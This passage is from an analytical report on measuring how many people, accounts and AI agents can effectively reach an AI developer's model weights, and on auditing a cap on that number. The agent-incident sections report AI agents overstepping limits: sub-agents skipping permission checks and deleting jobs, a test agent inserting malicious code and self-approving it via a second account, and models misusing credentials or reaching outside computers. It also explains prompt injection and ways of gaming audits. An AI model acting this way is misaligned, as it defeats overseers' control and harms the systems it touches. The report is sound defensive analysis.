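| Heat-ray, ten rounds | 41 |

The reported 96% reduction is the fall from 981 to 41. More than half of it came from the 78 changes in the first round. Nine of these removed administrator rights from groups, some with thousands of members. The other 69 dealt with automated scripts that used powerful accounts to log in to many machines.

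Dunagan and colleagues calculated the 96% by deleting the accepted edges from the graph and searching it again. The figure also depends on the threshold of 1,000 machines, which is only about 0.5% of the organisation. They kept larger numbers confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a typical attacker could have reached 1,001 machines or nearly all of them.

More importantly for counting access, Heat-ray measures how many machines can be reached from a starting point (blast radius), and the published results don't show how many starting points led to any particular machine (exposure). Nearly every machine could have had a route to the same 1,000 badly protected desktops while almost none had a route to the most sensitive server. The suggested deletions also aim to separate machines in general. A developer could make all of them and still leave every route to its weights open, if those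 routes were few and crossed edges that mattered little to the rest of the network.

### A network with little room to move

Powell (2019), in *The epidemiology of lateral movement*, found a very different result in a Windows network of 3,791 systems. Powell built a graph with an edge wherever a local administrator account on one system could administer another, then merged similar systems and those that belonged to the same user, which left 3,389 nodes. An attacker starting from one node could reach only 2.9 others on average.

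The average node could reach 2.9 others and be reached from 2.9 others; the two averages are equal because every route has one start and one end. But two systems at the centre of the network each had direct edges from 1,853 others, more than half the graph. Those two account for over a third of all pairs in which one node can reach the other. The remaining nodes could be reached from fewer than two others on average.

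If a security team kept its most valuable file on one of the two central systems and looked only at the average, it would underestimate how many people could access the file by a factor of several hundred.

Powell's average isn't directly comparable with Heat-ray's results because it covers only administrator rights. Later in the analysis, Powell added login sessions, which create further routes. Disabling remote logins by local accounts cut the average from 2.9 to 1.87. Powell warns that the numbers are specific to this network and presents them as a demonstration of the method. They are still a counterexample to the idea that every large Windows network is almost completely open.

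### Where the 70% figure comes from

SpecterOps' *BloodHound Enterprise* (2025), a product datasheet, gives a figure that looks much more like an effective count. It reports that, on average, over 70% of users in an Active Directory domain have at least one attack path to Tier Zero, the systems and accounts that control everything else in the domain, such as the domain controllers that manage its logins. The figure concerns a named target and includes routes of more than one step.

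The datasheet doesn't give the number of organisations, the dates or the method. Nor does an earlier edition of SpecterOps' *BloodHound Enterprise*, which contains the same claim. The closest thing to a description of the sample is in *From Access to Attack Paths* (Atkinson, 2025), a sponsored article by the company's chief technology officer. Atkinson says that every deployment of the company's software has found at least one ordinary user with a path to critical resources, and then gives the 70% average. So the sample probably consists of SpecterOps' customers, but Atkinson doesn't say how many there were or how the company calculated the average.

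The definition of the percentage also varies, so one domain could have three different values. In the datasheets, it is the percentage of all users with paths to Tier Zero. Atkinson's figure is for users without special privileges and covers paths to any "high-value target", which can include a business-critical system. The figure in SpecterOps' product documentation is for principals, which include computers as well as users.

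The doctoral thesis *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* has since repeated the number, attributing it to "surveyed networks" and citing a magazine article by Atkinson. Cyber Defense Magazine carried the claim in almost the same words as the datasheet. The source is a company describing the problem its product solves, but a reader of the thesis could easily assume that somebody had conducted a survey.

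SpecterOps sells software to address this problem. Risky Business' *SpecterOps BloodHound Enterprise*, a product guide on a site that SpecterOps sponsors, puts the price at about $20,000 a year for the smallest customers and $100,000 to $300,000 for large companies. This commercial interest is a reason to want the method published, but it doesn't make the figure false. The customers may also be unrepresentative, since some may have bought the software because they knew their directory was in a bad state, and others may take security more seriously than most.

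Average exposure also depends on when SpecterOps measured it. Its *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) reports that customers often reduced their Tier Zero exposure by over 30% in the first 30 days, and that one eliminated it within about six months, so an average over first scans would be higher than an average over all current customers.

Even a well-documented average would not show how much exposure varies between organisations. Suppose SpecterOps measured ten domains of equal size. An average of 70% could mean that each had an exposure of 70%, or that seven were at nearly 100% and three at nearly zero. The uneven pattern is quite plausible, because a single mistake can expose everybody. Risky Business describes a typical first finding in which every account in the organisation can change a policy that applies to a Tier Zero server. Removing that permission takes about half an hour.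 If exposure depends so heavily on mistakes like this, an average is a poor prediction for any one company.

The result also depends on which types of edge the software includes. BloodHound, the program behind the figure, began in 2016 with a few types and had more than 130 by 2025. SpecterOps says new types revealed routes in directories that had seemed to have none. It also says its old way of representing trust between domains often produced false routes, because the ability to log in to a system doesn't imply the ability to control it.

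The broad claim that many old directories are badly exposed is more credible than the exact percentage. Kohler (2021), in *Active Directory Attack Paths*, points out that Active Directory dates from 1999 and that most administrators stay in the job for two to five years, so a directory may contain decisions by several teams that nobody remembers. SpecterOps describes companies where every domain user had administrator rights on every workstation, sometimes for years, and nobody noticed because the users never used those rights. Heat-ray, whose researchers weren't selling anything to the organisation they studied, found similar mistakes in 2007.

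Atkinson goes further and concludes that an attacker who tricks a random user has a seven in ten chance of taking over the whole enterprise. That would follow only if every step of the attack path always worked, nobody stopped the attacker, and reaching any high-value target gave control of everything.

The 70% figure also isn't enough to calculate the ratio between the two counts, because SpecterOps doesn't report how many people were supposed to control Tier Zero. In a domain with 10,000 users, 7,000 might have a route. The effective count would then be 700 times the nominal count if ten people were authorised, but 70 times if 100 were.

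### Unused and excessive permissions

Surveys of cloud systems and machine identities often report alarming percentages, but few of these concern a named asset. The surveys tend to measure how many permissions go unused or how many identities have more access than they need, and neither figure is an effective count of who can obtain a particular asset.

The 40 engineers in the worked example use their permission to change the build code every day, and their jobs require it. A survey of unused or excessive permissions would not flag them, yet all 40 can obtain the weights. A reporting program might have permission to read 1,000 storage buckets but read only ten. If none of the 1,000 contains weights or leads to them, the program adds nothing to the effective count. Deleting its 990 unused permissions would improve the survey result but leave that count unchanged.

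*The Identity Underground Report*, from the security company Silverfort, found that 13% of user accounts were stale, or unused. It classified 31% of all users as service accounts with extensive access and little oversight. Either kind of account may or may not have a route to a particular file.

Two of Silverfort's other findings come closer to comparing an official list with actual access. Seven per cent of users regularly used administrator-level access without belonging to any administrator group, and more may have been able to. Silverfort also reports that one misconfiguration creates 109 "shadow admins" on average, who can reset a real administrator's password. They are one control step away from being administrators, so they would belong in an effective count of who can act as one. But adding up the misconfigurations would count some people several times, and the average doesn't show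 how many different people a typical company would find.

SpecterOps' *Trends in Identity APM 2026* (2026) quotes research by Entro Labs, part of another security company, which found that 97% of machine identities have excessive privileges. A figure this high barely distinguishes one company from another. Excessive privileges can mean anything from write access to one unnecessary log file to read access to every file the company owns.

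Entro also found that over 5.5% of machine identities in AWS were full administrators, and up to 18% in some organisations. A full administrator of an AWS account can normally read the files in that account or grant itself permission to do so. If a developer kept its weights in an account with 2,000 machine identities, 110 of them would have access at 5.5% and 360 at 18%, not counting anyone who could control those identities. A developer could avoid this by keeping the weights in a separate account with few identities, since an administrator of one AWS account does not automatically control another.

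Network surveys measure which servers a computer can connect to. Zero Networks' *80% of Enterprise Servers Are Wide Open Once Attackers Get Inside* (2026) analysed a month of activity in 312 companies' networks. It found that a computer anywhere inside the network could open a connection to 80% of servers, and that 87% of servers accepted remote logins from a broad range of internal machines. The person using the computer still needs an account that the server accepts, so most employees who can connect to a server may be unable to read anything on it.

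The same survey found that 12% of organisations had direct administrative pathways from users' devices to servers. These pathways are closer to real control steps, but the figure doesn't show how many people could use them. Zero Networks, which sells software that restricts connections inside a network, documents its sample much better than SpecterOps does, but its measurements are further from an effective count.

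### Would an AI developer look the same?

An AI developer's weight store differs from an old company directory in ways that could make the gap smaller or larger.

OpenAI and Anthropic have the advantage of being relatively new. They date from 2015 and 2021, so neither has permissions left over from 1999. A store built specifically for weights may be newer still, and it can be kept separate from ordinary office systems, with few people needing direct access. Some evidence suggests that newer systems start out cleaner. SpecterOps says that when it first mapped Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud directory, the results were often less interesting than those from Active Directory, where it almost always found critical paths.

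Cloud directories that had looked safe turned out to have routes to their most powerful roles once SpecterOps added edges for accounts that companies synchronise between the old directory and the cloud one. Someone who controls an employee's account in the old directory may be able to log in to the matching cloud account. In a 2024 analysis, SpecterOps found that every environment it examined synchronised at least some privileged roles.

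A weight store could have the same problem. If its administrators log in with their ordinary company accounts, everyone who can take over those accounts has a route to the weights, however carefully the developer has configured the store. These routes disappear only if the administrators have separate accounts that the main directory can't reset. The state of the login system may therefore matter more than the age of the store.

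Research clusters, the large groups of machines on which developers train and test models, could make the gap larger. They depend on shared services, such as programs that schedule jobs, distribute software and monitor hardware. Many of these services need extensive access to every machine, and people who can change a service's code or settings can often use that access. Heat-ray's first round found a similar pattern in scripts that logged in to many machines with powerful accounts. Researchers also need to run their own code on the cluster, which most office workers don't need to do on a company's servers.

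The number of machine identities is also growing. SpecterOps cites industry estimates of about 20 machine identities for every human one, and expects AI agents to raise this ratio because each agent needs its own identity. Zero Networks reports that roughly 80% of companies have deployed internal AI agents and that two-thirds lack policies for governing them. AI developers presumably use agents more than most companies do, though they may also have better policies.

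A developer would be mistaken to rely on the skill of its staff. Kohler says the company's customers ask the same worried question about their first results, whether they are small organisations or among the 50 largest American companies, with highly trained teams. This is a vendor's impression rather than a measurement, but it fits how the routes arise. Each permission can be sensible on its own, so even a skilled administrator who sees only one has no reason to object.

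The directory figures leave out much of the relevant infrastructure. Risky Business notes that BloodHound Enterprise doesn't cover permissions in AWS or Google's cloud. SpecterOps didn't announce coverage of GitHub, where many companies keep their code, until March 2026. The earlier 70% figure would therefore have missed the route of an engineer who changes a training job's code on GitHub to obtain the weights from cloud storage.

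Nobody appears to have published both counts for an AI developer's weights, so the ratio between them is unknown. The figures from other organisations are too far apart to estimate it. For a developer with 5,000 employees, the effective count would be 3,500 if 70% had a route to the weights, but about four if the weights were as hard to reach as the average system in Powell's network, before login sessions are taken into account. Neither is a serious estimate, because the 70% comes from unidentified customers and Powell's figure counts systems rather than people.

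The ratio would also be a poor measure of security on its own. A developer with 20 people on its official list and 200 who could obtain the weights has a ratio of ten. It could reduce the ratio to one by adding the other 180 people to the list, which would make the list accurate but wouldn't protect the weights. Readers need both counts to tell whether the ratio fell because fewer people could obtain the weights or because the list grew.

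Secrecy is likely to be a bigger obstacle to publishing the count than computation. Heat-ray's ten rounds took less than half an hour on a 2000s server, although the systems that collected its data had taken several person-years to build. Dunagan and colleagues studied only one organisation in detail because the data amounted to a map for breaking into it, and an AI developer would have the same reason to keep its graph private. It would have much less reason to withhold the total, which does not show an attacker how to get in.

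## What AI developers' disclosures and incidents show

AI developers describe in some detail how they protect their weights, but none appears to have published how many people can obtain them. The closest thing to a public estimate comes from an argument on an internet forum, where participants' figures ranged from tens to thousands depending on what they meant by access.

### Descriptions without head counts

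In Google DeepMind's 2025 paper, Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many people can end up with access to a model's weights because so many teams help to collect data and train it. Their first remedy is least privilege, with access that lasts only as long as somebody needs it. They also describe a dedicated team that continuously checks who has access to which part of the model infrastructure and how each person uses it. Such a team probably has much of the data needed for both counts. But the paper's "many" could mean 50 people or 1,000, and it isn't clear whether it includes people like Dana, who can reach the weights without being on the list.

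OpenAI says in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) that several people must approve access to the storage that holds its research models' weights, and that it limits the traffic leaving its research systems. It doesn't say how many people have approval, or how many can change the approval system.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the ASL-3 measures that the company introduced in May 2025 to stop most attackers other than states that specifically target Anthropic. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires automatically.

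Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten notable controls on the weights. The last column of this table is an inference from Anthropic's short descriptions.

| Control | What it does | Likely effect on an effective count |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow down copying and make it easier to detect | None, unless the limit is very strict |
| Two-party approval | Requires a second employee to approve access | Fewer people can act alone |
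| Software allowlist | Lets only approved programs run on employees' devices | None, but malware is harder to use |
| Hardware security keys | Make it harder to steal a login with a fake website | None for employees |
| Device authorisation | Admits only approved company devices | None for employees who have one |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Stop people writing weights to outside storage | May exclude some people who can read the weights but not take them away |
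| Short sessions | Make privileged users log in again every hour | None, but a stolen session is useful for less time |
| Network segmentation | Separates more and less sensitive systems | Fewer routes between them |
| Central monitoring | Looks for suspicious activity | None |
| Network source rules | Reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations | None for people working from approved ones |

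Most of these controls make an attack harder or more conspicuous without changing who has a route to the weights. This is a sensible way to protect weights, but a developer could have all ten controls and still have an effective count of almost any size.

Two-party approval probably affects the count most, but how much depends on who can bypass it. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was still working on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. It also required extra reviews for "some changes" to sensitive code. A reader can't tell from these statements whether the exceptions cover three people or 300.

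Anthropic listed the same ten controls in its August 2026 risk report. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the public version omits caveats about six of them and doesn't identify which six. Anthropic has a good reason to hide weaknesses from attackers, but an outsider estimating the effective count from the list would not know which controls to trust.

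*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published at the end of August, says the company has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. This is the closest Anthropic has come to reporting a change in the count. It is more informative than a statement about the official list would be, because it covers machine identities and access to whole systems, not just the weights file. But it doesn't give the number of accounts, so the reduction could be from 2,000 to 1,900 or from 200 to 20.

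A count of people with "standing" access also leaves out those who can get access by asking for it. Suppose 300 employees give up permanent access and must instead request it with a colleague's approval. The number with standing access falls by 300. If nobody can bypass the approval, the number who can act alone falls too. But if any of the 300 can approve another's request, any two of them can still obtain the weights by working together.

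Anthropic reported in 2025 that 5.2% of its employees worked in security and related roles, and in 2026 that it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These figures reflect how much effort the company puts into protection, but not how many people it has to protect the weights from.

### Who counts as an insider?

The forum argument concerned Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the company's safety commitments. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" for any model that required ASL-3. The policy required protection against corporate espionage teams but not against sophisticated insiders, whom it defined as insiders who have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to "systems that process model weights".

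This definition is much closer to an effective count than to an official list. Dana can log in to a machine that runs a training job, so Dana would count as a sophisticated insider even without permission to read the weights file.

The definition also reverses the usual incentive, which is for a developer under a cap to keep the count low. Under its policy, Anthropic had not promised to stop anyone in the excluded group, so defining that group more broadly made the promise easier to keep.

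Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, challenged the policy there in November 2025. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025), the argument runs as follows:

1. Anthropic sells access to its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, in many regions, so the weights must be in many of those companies' data centres.
2. A senior executive at one of the three could order an espionage team to steal the weights. The team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines, for example by altering the access logs.
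3. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights from a running machine.
4. Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams, so it was probably breaking its promise.

Habryka did not think such a theft was likely, and in the discussion guessed a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it and a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Habryka objected that the policy named a type of attacker and made no exception for the three companies best placed to attack.

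Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions for partners. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships, and his reply gave readers no way to check whether the protections would stop a cloud company's own staff.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, instead thought that Habryka's scenario fell outside the policy because it involved sophisticated insiders, and that "insider" could include people at partner companies. Habryka replied that this reading would exclude roughly 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas Habryka and others who had read the policy had expected 50 to 100.

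Karnofsky doubted the larger figure, saying that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners were unlikely to have *authorised* access to the weights. Habryka pointed out that the policy referred to access to systems that process weights, without mentioning authorisation. A data-centre employee can have that access without permission to read the weights. Karnofsky then explained that he had been thinking of authorised access, and that even after asking around he wasn't sure why the policy used the other wording.

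If sophisticated insiders were only the people with authorised access, the excluded group was much smaller. It no longer included cloud employees who could access the machines but weren't authorised to read the weights, so Anthropic had promised to stop them. Karnofsky accepted this and said his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such employees, though he wasn't familiar with all the details of how it had vetted its partners' security. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic was so well protected.

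By the end, Habryka estimated that hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, had both the opportunity and the motive to get the weights, depending on whom Anthropic considered authorised at the cloud companies. Habryka guessed the size of each group without permission data, and the estimates varied by a factor of up to a hundred as the definition changed.

Another commenter challenged the third step of Habryka's argument. Amazon's Nitro System, which runs its cloud servers, has no mechanism that lets Amazon's staff, even those with the highest privileges, see customers' data. The security company NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The commenter argued that any competent cloud provider would have similar protections, so someone who can walk up to a server can't necessarily read what is on it.

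Habryka argues that this kind of protection is very hard to maintain against people with unlimited physical access. He cites a paper from Anthropic on what data centres would need to do to keep models confidential, and says most of those measures are not yet standard practice. One such measure is the hardware enclave, which Shah and colleagues describe as a part of the processor that encrypts data before it leaves the chip, so an intruder who reads the machine's memory gets only encrypted data. They say enclaves are easier to introduce for running a finished model than for training one, where they require bigger changes to the infrastructure and make debugging harder.

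The two sides may both be right, because they are counting different things. If Nitro works as Amazon says, a permission graph would have no arrows from Amazon's administrators to the weights. The graph would also not show an attack on the memory chips, because such an attack uses no permission. A count based only on permissions could therefore include almost no cloud employees, while one that also covers physical attacks could add hundreds. Anyone who applies RAND's caps to a developer that rents its computers would have to choose between these two counts.

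The exclusion is also a problem because criminals don't need an insider's cooperation. As another commenter noted, hackers typically break into an insider's account and use its access. Anthropic's policy promised protection against organised criminals, so the company still had to protect the accounts of all the insiders it had excluded. The broader count is the relevant one for that purpose.

Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. Three months later, Anthropic's February risk report still defined sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights". The dispute therefore did not produce a clear public definition of these insiders or a count of them.

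Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's newer policy recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic doesn't claim to meet this standard. Its August report still excludes sophisticated insiders, and the company says no frontier developer can currently stop them.

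### Incidents that reached model files

An incident can reveal a way to obtain model weights that the developer's published description leaves out. In two public cases, people outside a company got access to its model files, and an official list of employees would have been little help in identifying them.

In 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft published a link on GitHub for downloading some image-recognition models. The link contained a token, a string of characters that gives storage access to anyone who has it. The researchers meant to share a few files, but the token allowed people to download, change and delete anything in the entire storage account. The security company Wiz found the link in 2023 and reported that the account held 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers that contained passwords and secret keys. Microsoft cancelled the token two days after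 Wiz reported it.

Anyone with the link could use it without being on a list or even having a Microsoft account. Wiz reached model files, though the ones Microsoft meant to share were public anyway. The more serious danger was that an attacker could have changed those files, or used the passwords in the backups to reach something more valuable.

An analyst who built a permission graph from every policy at Microsoft would have missed the token in this case. Wiz explained that a user's own computer creates this type of token, so an administrator had no way of knowing that it existed or who had it. Once somebody publishes such a token, the effective count for everything it opens is the number of people who can find the link. Here, that was potentially anyone on the internet.

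In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a language model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said that miqu was a compressed copy of an old Mistral model and that an employee of one of Mistral's early customers had leaked it.

Mistral had chosen to give this customer a copy, so the customer was in a sense on the list. The customer's employee had no permission to publish the model but already had access to the file and only had to upload it. Mensch didn't say whether Mistral knew which of the customer's staff could open the file. If a developer gives copies to three customers and each lets 40 employees read them, the developer's effective count rises by 120 even if nothing changes inside the company. The developer may be unable to count those employees because their permissions are in the customers'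 systems.

### Incidents that stopped short of the weights

In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. It later sued the intern for allegedly tampering with code. ByteDance said that its commercial models were unaffected, and there was no public report that the intern had taken any weights.

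The intern had some legitimate access, but not permission to disrupt colleagues' work. The case is the best public evidence for access through code. But sabotage is easier than theft, since a person can ruin a training run without being able to copy files out of the company. The case therefore doesn't prove that the intern should be counted among the people who could actually obtain the weights.

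By April 2026, contractors for data-labelling companies had gained access to Anthropic's models, but not to their weights. They exploited a flaw in a platform for collecting human feedback to obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program send requests to a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an outside tip alerted Anthropic after the access had been open for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

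The contractors were authorised to use the platform but not those models. They could only query the models, so they would not belong in a count of people who could obtain the weights. A permission graph would probably not have shown their access, because it depended on a software flaw.

It also started on a human feedback platform, and Anthropic later wrote that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Roughly 50,000 people had worked on those platforms over the preceding year, and only the contracting companies had vetted them. If an analyst leaves a platform like this out of the graph and it turns out to have a route to the weights, the count could be too low by tens of thousands.

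An intrusion that stops short of the weights doesn't show whether the intruders could have reached them. Suppose intruders enter a developer's business systems through another company's software and read internal messages but no weights. They may have stopped before trying every route. But more time might not have helped them, because network segmentation, one of the controls on Anthropic's list, is meant to keep intruders in business systems from reaching the weights.

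### AI agents as principals

AI agents are programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps, often by writing and running code. They need permissions to do this, so each agent either is a principal or acts on behalf of one. Agents make counting harder because they can create more agents.

Anthropic's August report describes an incident in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster that held very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started sub-agents with a setting that skips permission checks. Anthropic wasn't monitoring the employee's use of AI or the sub-agents. It found out about the sub-agents when one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Mowshowitz's review, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), and the security commentary both recount the incident.

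Anthropic believes that the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It says it now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, although its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of such clusters. Neither account of the report says that the sub-agents could read weights. But if the sensitive resources had included weights, a count taken before the employee began the task would have left out all the sub-agents.

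The effect of agents on the count depends on how they log in. If an employee who can read the weights starts 50 agents that all use the employee's account, the graph still has one principal. If each agent has its own identity, the number of machine identities rises by 50 and falls again when the agents finish. The number of people who can obtain the weights stays the same in both cases, because the agents have only the access that the employee could already give them.

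The number of agents at a particular moment is therefore a poor number to cap. It would make more sense to count the people and programs that can start an agent with access to the weights, and to report separately how many such agents can run at once. The second number still matters because fifty agents have more opportunities than one to make a mistake or misuse a credential, even if the graph represents them all as the same employee.

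An agent can also give access to people who never had it. Attackers can hide instructions in the web pages, messages and bug reports that agents read, a technique called prompt injection. If an agent with access to the weights reads bug reports from the public, anyone who can submit one may have some chance of controlling the agent. An analyst could draw an arrow with a small probability for each of these people, because ordinary arrows would count the whole public as having access and leaving the arrows out would assume that prompt injection never works. Nobody would know exactly what the probability should be.

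Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it appears. In February, Anthropic reported that most employees using its coding agent let it change code and run simple commands without asking first. When the agent did ask, the employees' checks seemed weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, probably because nearly every command they saw was harmless. A developer shouldn't count an agent and its supervising employee as two independent people under a two-party rule.

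Agents may also be able to defeat the rule by themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity test 122 times in July 2026, with the models' normal safeguards removed and internet access switched on. In ten runs, agents acted against real targets. One agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, then used a second account it controlled to approve the change. The target was unrelated to model weights, but the same method would work against any approval system that checks for two accounts rather than two people.

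Agents could also make the gap between the two counts more dangerous because the official list restrains them less than it restrains people. An honest engineer with an unofficial route to the weights will usually leave it alone, and may not even know about it, but an agent trying hard to finish a task might use any route it finds. Anthropic says that its Claude Opus 4.6 model used login credentials in ways the user had not intended, though only very rarely.

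After Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computers during tests, a group of American lawmakers led by Congressman Greg Casar sent the company questions. Casar's office later complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully answered several of them, including which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach (the model's "blast radius"). A permission graph could help to answer that question.

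### What the record says about the total

None of these incidents was a confirmed theft of secret weights from a developer's own systems. The leaked Mistral model came from a customer that already had a copy, and the contractors at Anthropic could only query its models.

Even a record with no thefts would be only weak evidence that few people have a route to the weights. If each person with a route has an independent 0.1% chance per year of causing a theft, the chance of a year without one is 99% with ten people and 37% with 1,000. A year without a theft is less than three times as likely with ten people as with 1,000, although the number of people is a hundred times smaller. The evidence is weaker still if some thefts go unnoticed, which could happen because copying a file leaves the original in place.

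Counting incidents has a similar problem, because the total depends on both how many people have a route to the weights and how likely each is to use it. A developer should expect one incident a year if 1,000 people each have a 0.1% annual chance of causing one, or if 100 people each have a 1% chance. The developer therefore can't infer how many people have a route from the number of incidents alone.

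Each incident proves that at least one route existed, which is enough to show that an official list was incomplete. It may also reveal a group of people with the same route. If one contractor could get a key through a flaw in a platform, others on that platform probably could too. But this kind of investigation finds only people who share the known route, and misses anyone who could have reached the same system through a backup or a password reset.

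A developer can learn more from an incident by comparing the intruder's route with a permission graph recorded beforehand. If the graph contained the route, the developer had found the problem and failed to fix it. If the route was missing, an analyst can work out which kind of step the graph left out, add every instance of it, and run the count again.

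## Whether a cap can be verified by counting paths

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether at most 50 people can obtain a model's weights. An auditor would have to count everyone with a path to them, using data that comes mostly from the company being audited.

### An audit in six steps

| Step | Evidence | Who should supply it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the counting rule | A written definition of which people, control steps, coalition sizes and kinds of access count | Whoever sets the cap, before anyone sees a result |
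| 2. Inventory the copies | Storage records, training logs, backup schedules and contracts with companies that hold copies | The developer, its cloud providers and those companies |
| 3. Collect permissions | Policies, group memberships, code-approval rules and the owner of each account | The auditor, who exports them directly from each system |
| 4. Compute the count | The permission graph and a search program | The auditor, with the developer's own count for comparison |
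| 5. Test paths and barriers | Attempts to follow sampled routes and to get past supposed blocks | Testers who did not build the graph |
| 6. Repeat without notice | A record of every permission change since the last visit | Logs that the developer's administrators cannot edit |

Choosing the counting rule first matters more than the order of the other steps. In the worked example, the same company met a cap of 50 under some counting rules and exceeded it under others, so a developer that chose the rule last could choose one that let it meet the cap.

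The inventory has to cover checkpoints as well as the finished model. Checkpoints are snapshots of the model that a developer saves regularly during training so that it can resume after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and that existing security standards don't adequately cover access to checkpoints. A run that saves one every hour for 90 days produces 2,160. Early checkpoints may be worth little to a thief, so the counting rule should specify which ones to include.

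Servers contain small controllers that let administrators manage them remotely. According to the same think tank, an intruder who takes over the network connecting these controllers may be able to spread across the whole cluster. An auditor who exports only the cloud policies would miss everyone who can log in to that network.

Two independent counts give a rough idea of how many people both missed. Suppose the developer finds 60 people with a route, the auditor finds 50, and 40 names are on both lists. The auditor found two-thirds of the developer's 60. If it also found two-thirds of everyone else with a route, the total is about 75, which is about five more than the 70 people on the two lists combined. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams will tend to look for the same well-known kinds of step.

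### What a result proves

Suppose an authorized tester starts from the account of Dana, the engineer who is not on the official list, and opens a harmless test file stored with the same permissions as the weights. This proves that effective access goes beyond the list, whatever the auditor later learns about the rest of the company. A search that finds no route for Dana proves much less, because the graph may be missing a copy of the weights, a system or a kind of step.

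If every step in the graph works, everyone the search finds has a real route, but the search may miss people, so the count is a lower bound. If the graph contains every copy and every working step, but perhaps also some steps that don't work, the search finds everyone with a real route and the count is an upper bound. The count is exact if the graph is complete and every step in it works. If the graph is incomplete and also includes steps that don't work, the count could be too high, too low, or correct by accident but with the wrong people in it.

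Real graphs usually have both faults, as the tests of search tools showed. An auditor can deal with this by running the search twice. The first run uses only steps that testers have confirmed, and gives a low count, L. The second includes every step that anyone considers plausible, and gives a high count, U. Under a cap of 50:

- If L is 58, the developer has broken the cap.
- If U is 45, the developer has met it, unless the graph lacks a copy or a kind of step.
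- If L is 26 and U is 66, the audit has not settled the matter, and testers should look at the steps that account for the difference.

Mistakes about who owns an account can make either bound wrong. L may be too high if one person with two accounts is counted twice, and U may be too low if three people who share an account are counted as one.

Testers can check each kind of step once instead of following a separate route for every person. In the worked example, eight kinds of step account for all 66 people with a route. Once testers have confirmed each kind, they mainly need to check that nothing blocks particular individuals.

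Auditors can also look for missing steps without using the graph, by picking employees at random and having a skilled team try to reach the weights from each one's account. Suppose the company has 5,000 employees and 100 attempts all fail. If the team always finds a route when one exists, the auditors can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of employees have one. But 3% is 150 people, three times the cap. Lowering that limit to the cap of 50 would take about 300 failed attempts. If the team finds a real route only half the time, 100 failures are consistent with about 300 people having one.

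### Meeting a cap without reducing the risk

A cap gives a developer a reason to lower the number, and some ways of doing so leave the weights as exposed as before.

The simplest way to lower the count without reducing access is to let people share an account. If 30 administrators use one login instead of their own, the number of accounts falls by 29. The auditor should include the place where the company stores the password in the graph and count everyone who can retrieve the password from it. This can still miss people who remember the password. It is better to replace the shared login with personal ones, tied to hardware keys, before the count begins.

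Unrecorded copies are harder to find, but weights are large, so an auditor can compare the storage the developer pays for with the storage in the inventory. The auditor can also compare the number of checkpoints in the training logs with the number on the list. A compressed copy of 250 GB would be easier to hide among ordinary research data than the full terabyte. Automatic searches for files that look like weights would help, although encryption could defeat them. Logs of large transfers out of the weight store would show some copies the searches miss.

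A developer might also move access outside the group that the cap covers. If the cap applies to employees, contractors could do the same work. If it applies to people, 300 engineers could control a machine identity that holds the permission. The rule should count everyone with access, whoever employs them, including everyone who can direct a machine identity that has access. The developer should give another company a copy of the weights only if that company lets the auditor see its permissions.

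AI agents make it harder to trace access back to people. Anthropic told METR, a non-profit evaluator, that without further safeguards it did not expect to give Claude Opus 4.6 higher security permissions than a single insider has. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) mostly accepts this, but adds that Claude presumably has many more places to look for ways to gain privileges than any one employee does. The same model may work in hundreds of employees' sessions at once, each with different permissions. An auditor should therefore also report what the model could reach if all its sessions acted together.

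Finally, a developer could remove permissions before an audit and restore them afterwards. Surprise visits help only partly. If the extra permissions exist on a quarter of all days, an auditor who visits on four random days has a 68% chance of finding them. A complete log of permission changes covers every day, as long as the system sends it straight to storage that the developer's administrators can't alter. The cap could also apply to everyone who had a route at any time during the year, so that removing access for a day wouldn't lower the count. This would be a stricter rule, because a company that has 40 people with a route at a time and replaces 15 of them during the year would have a count of 55.

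### The graph as a map for thieves

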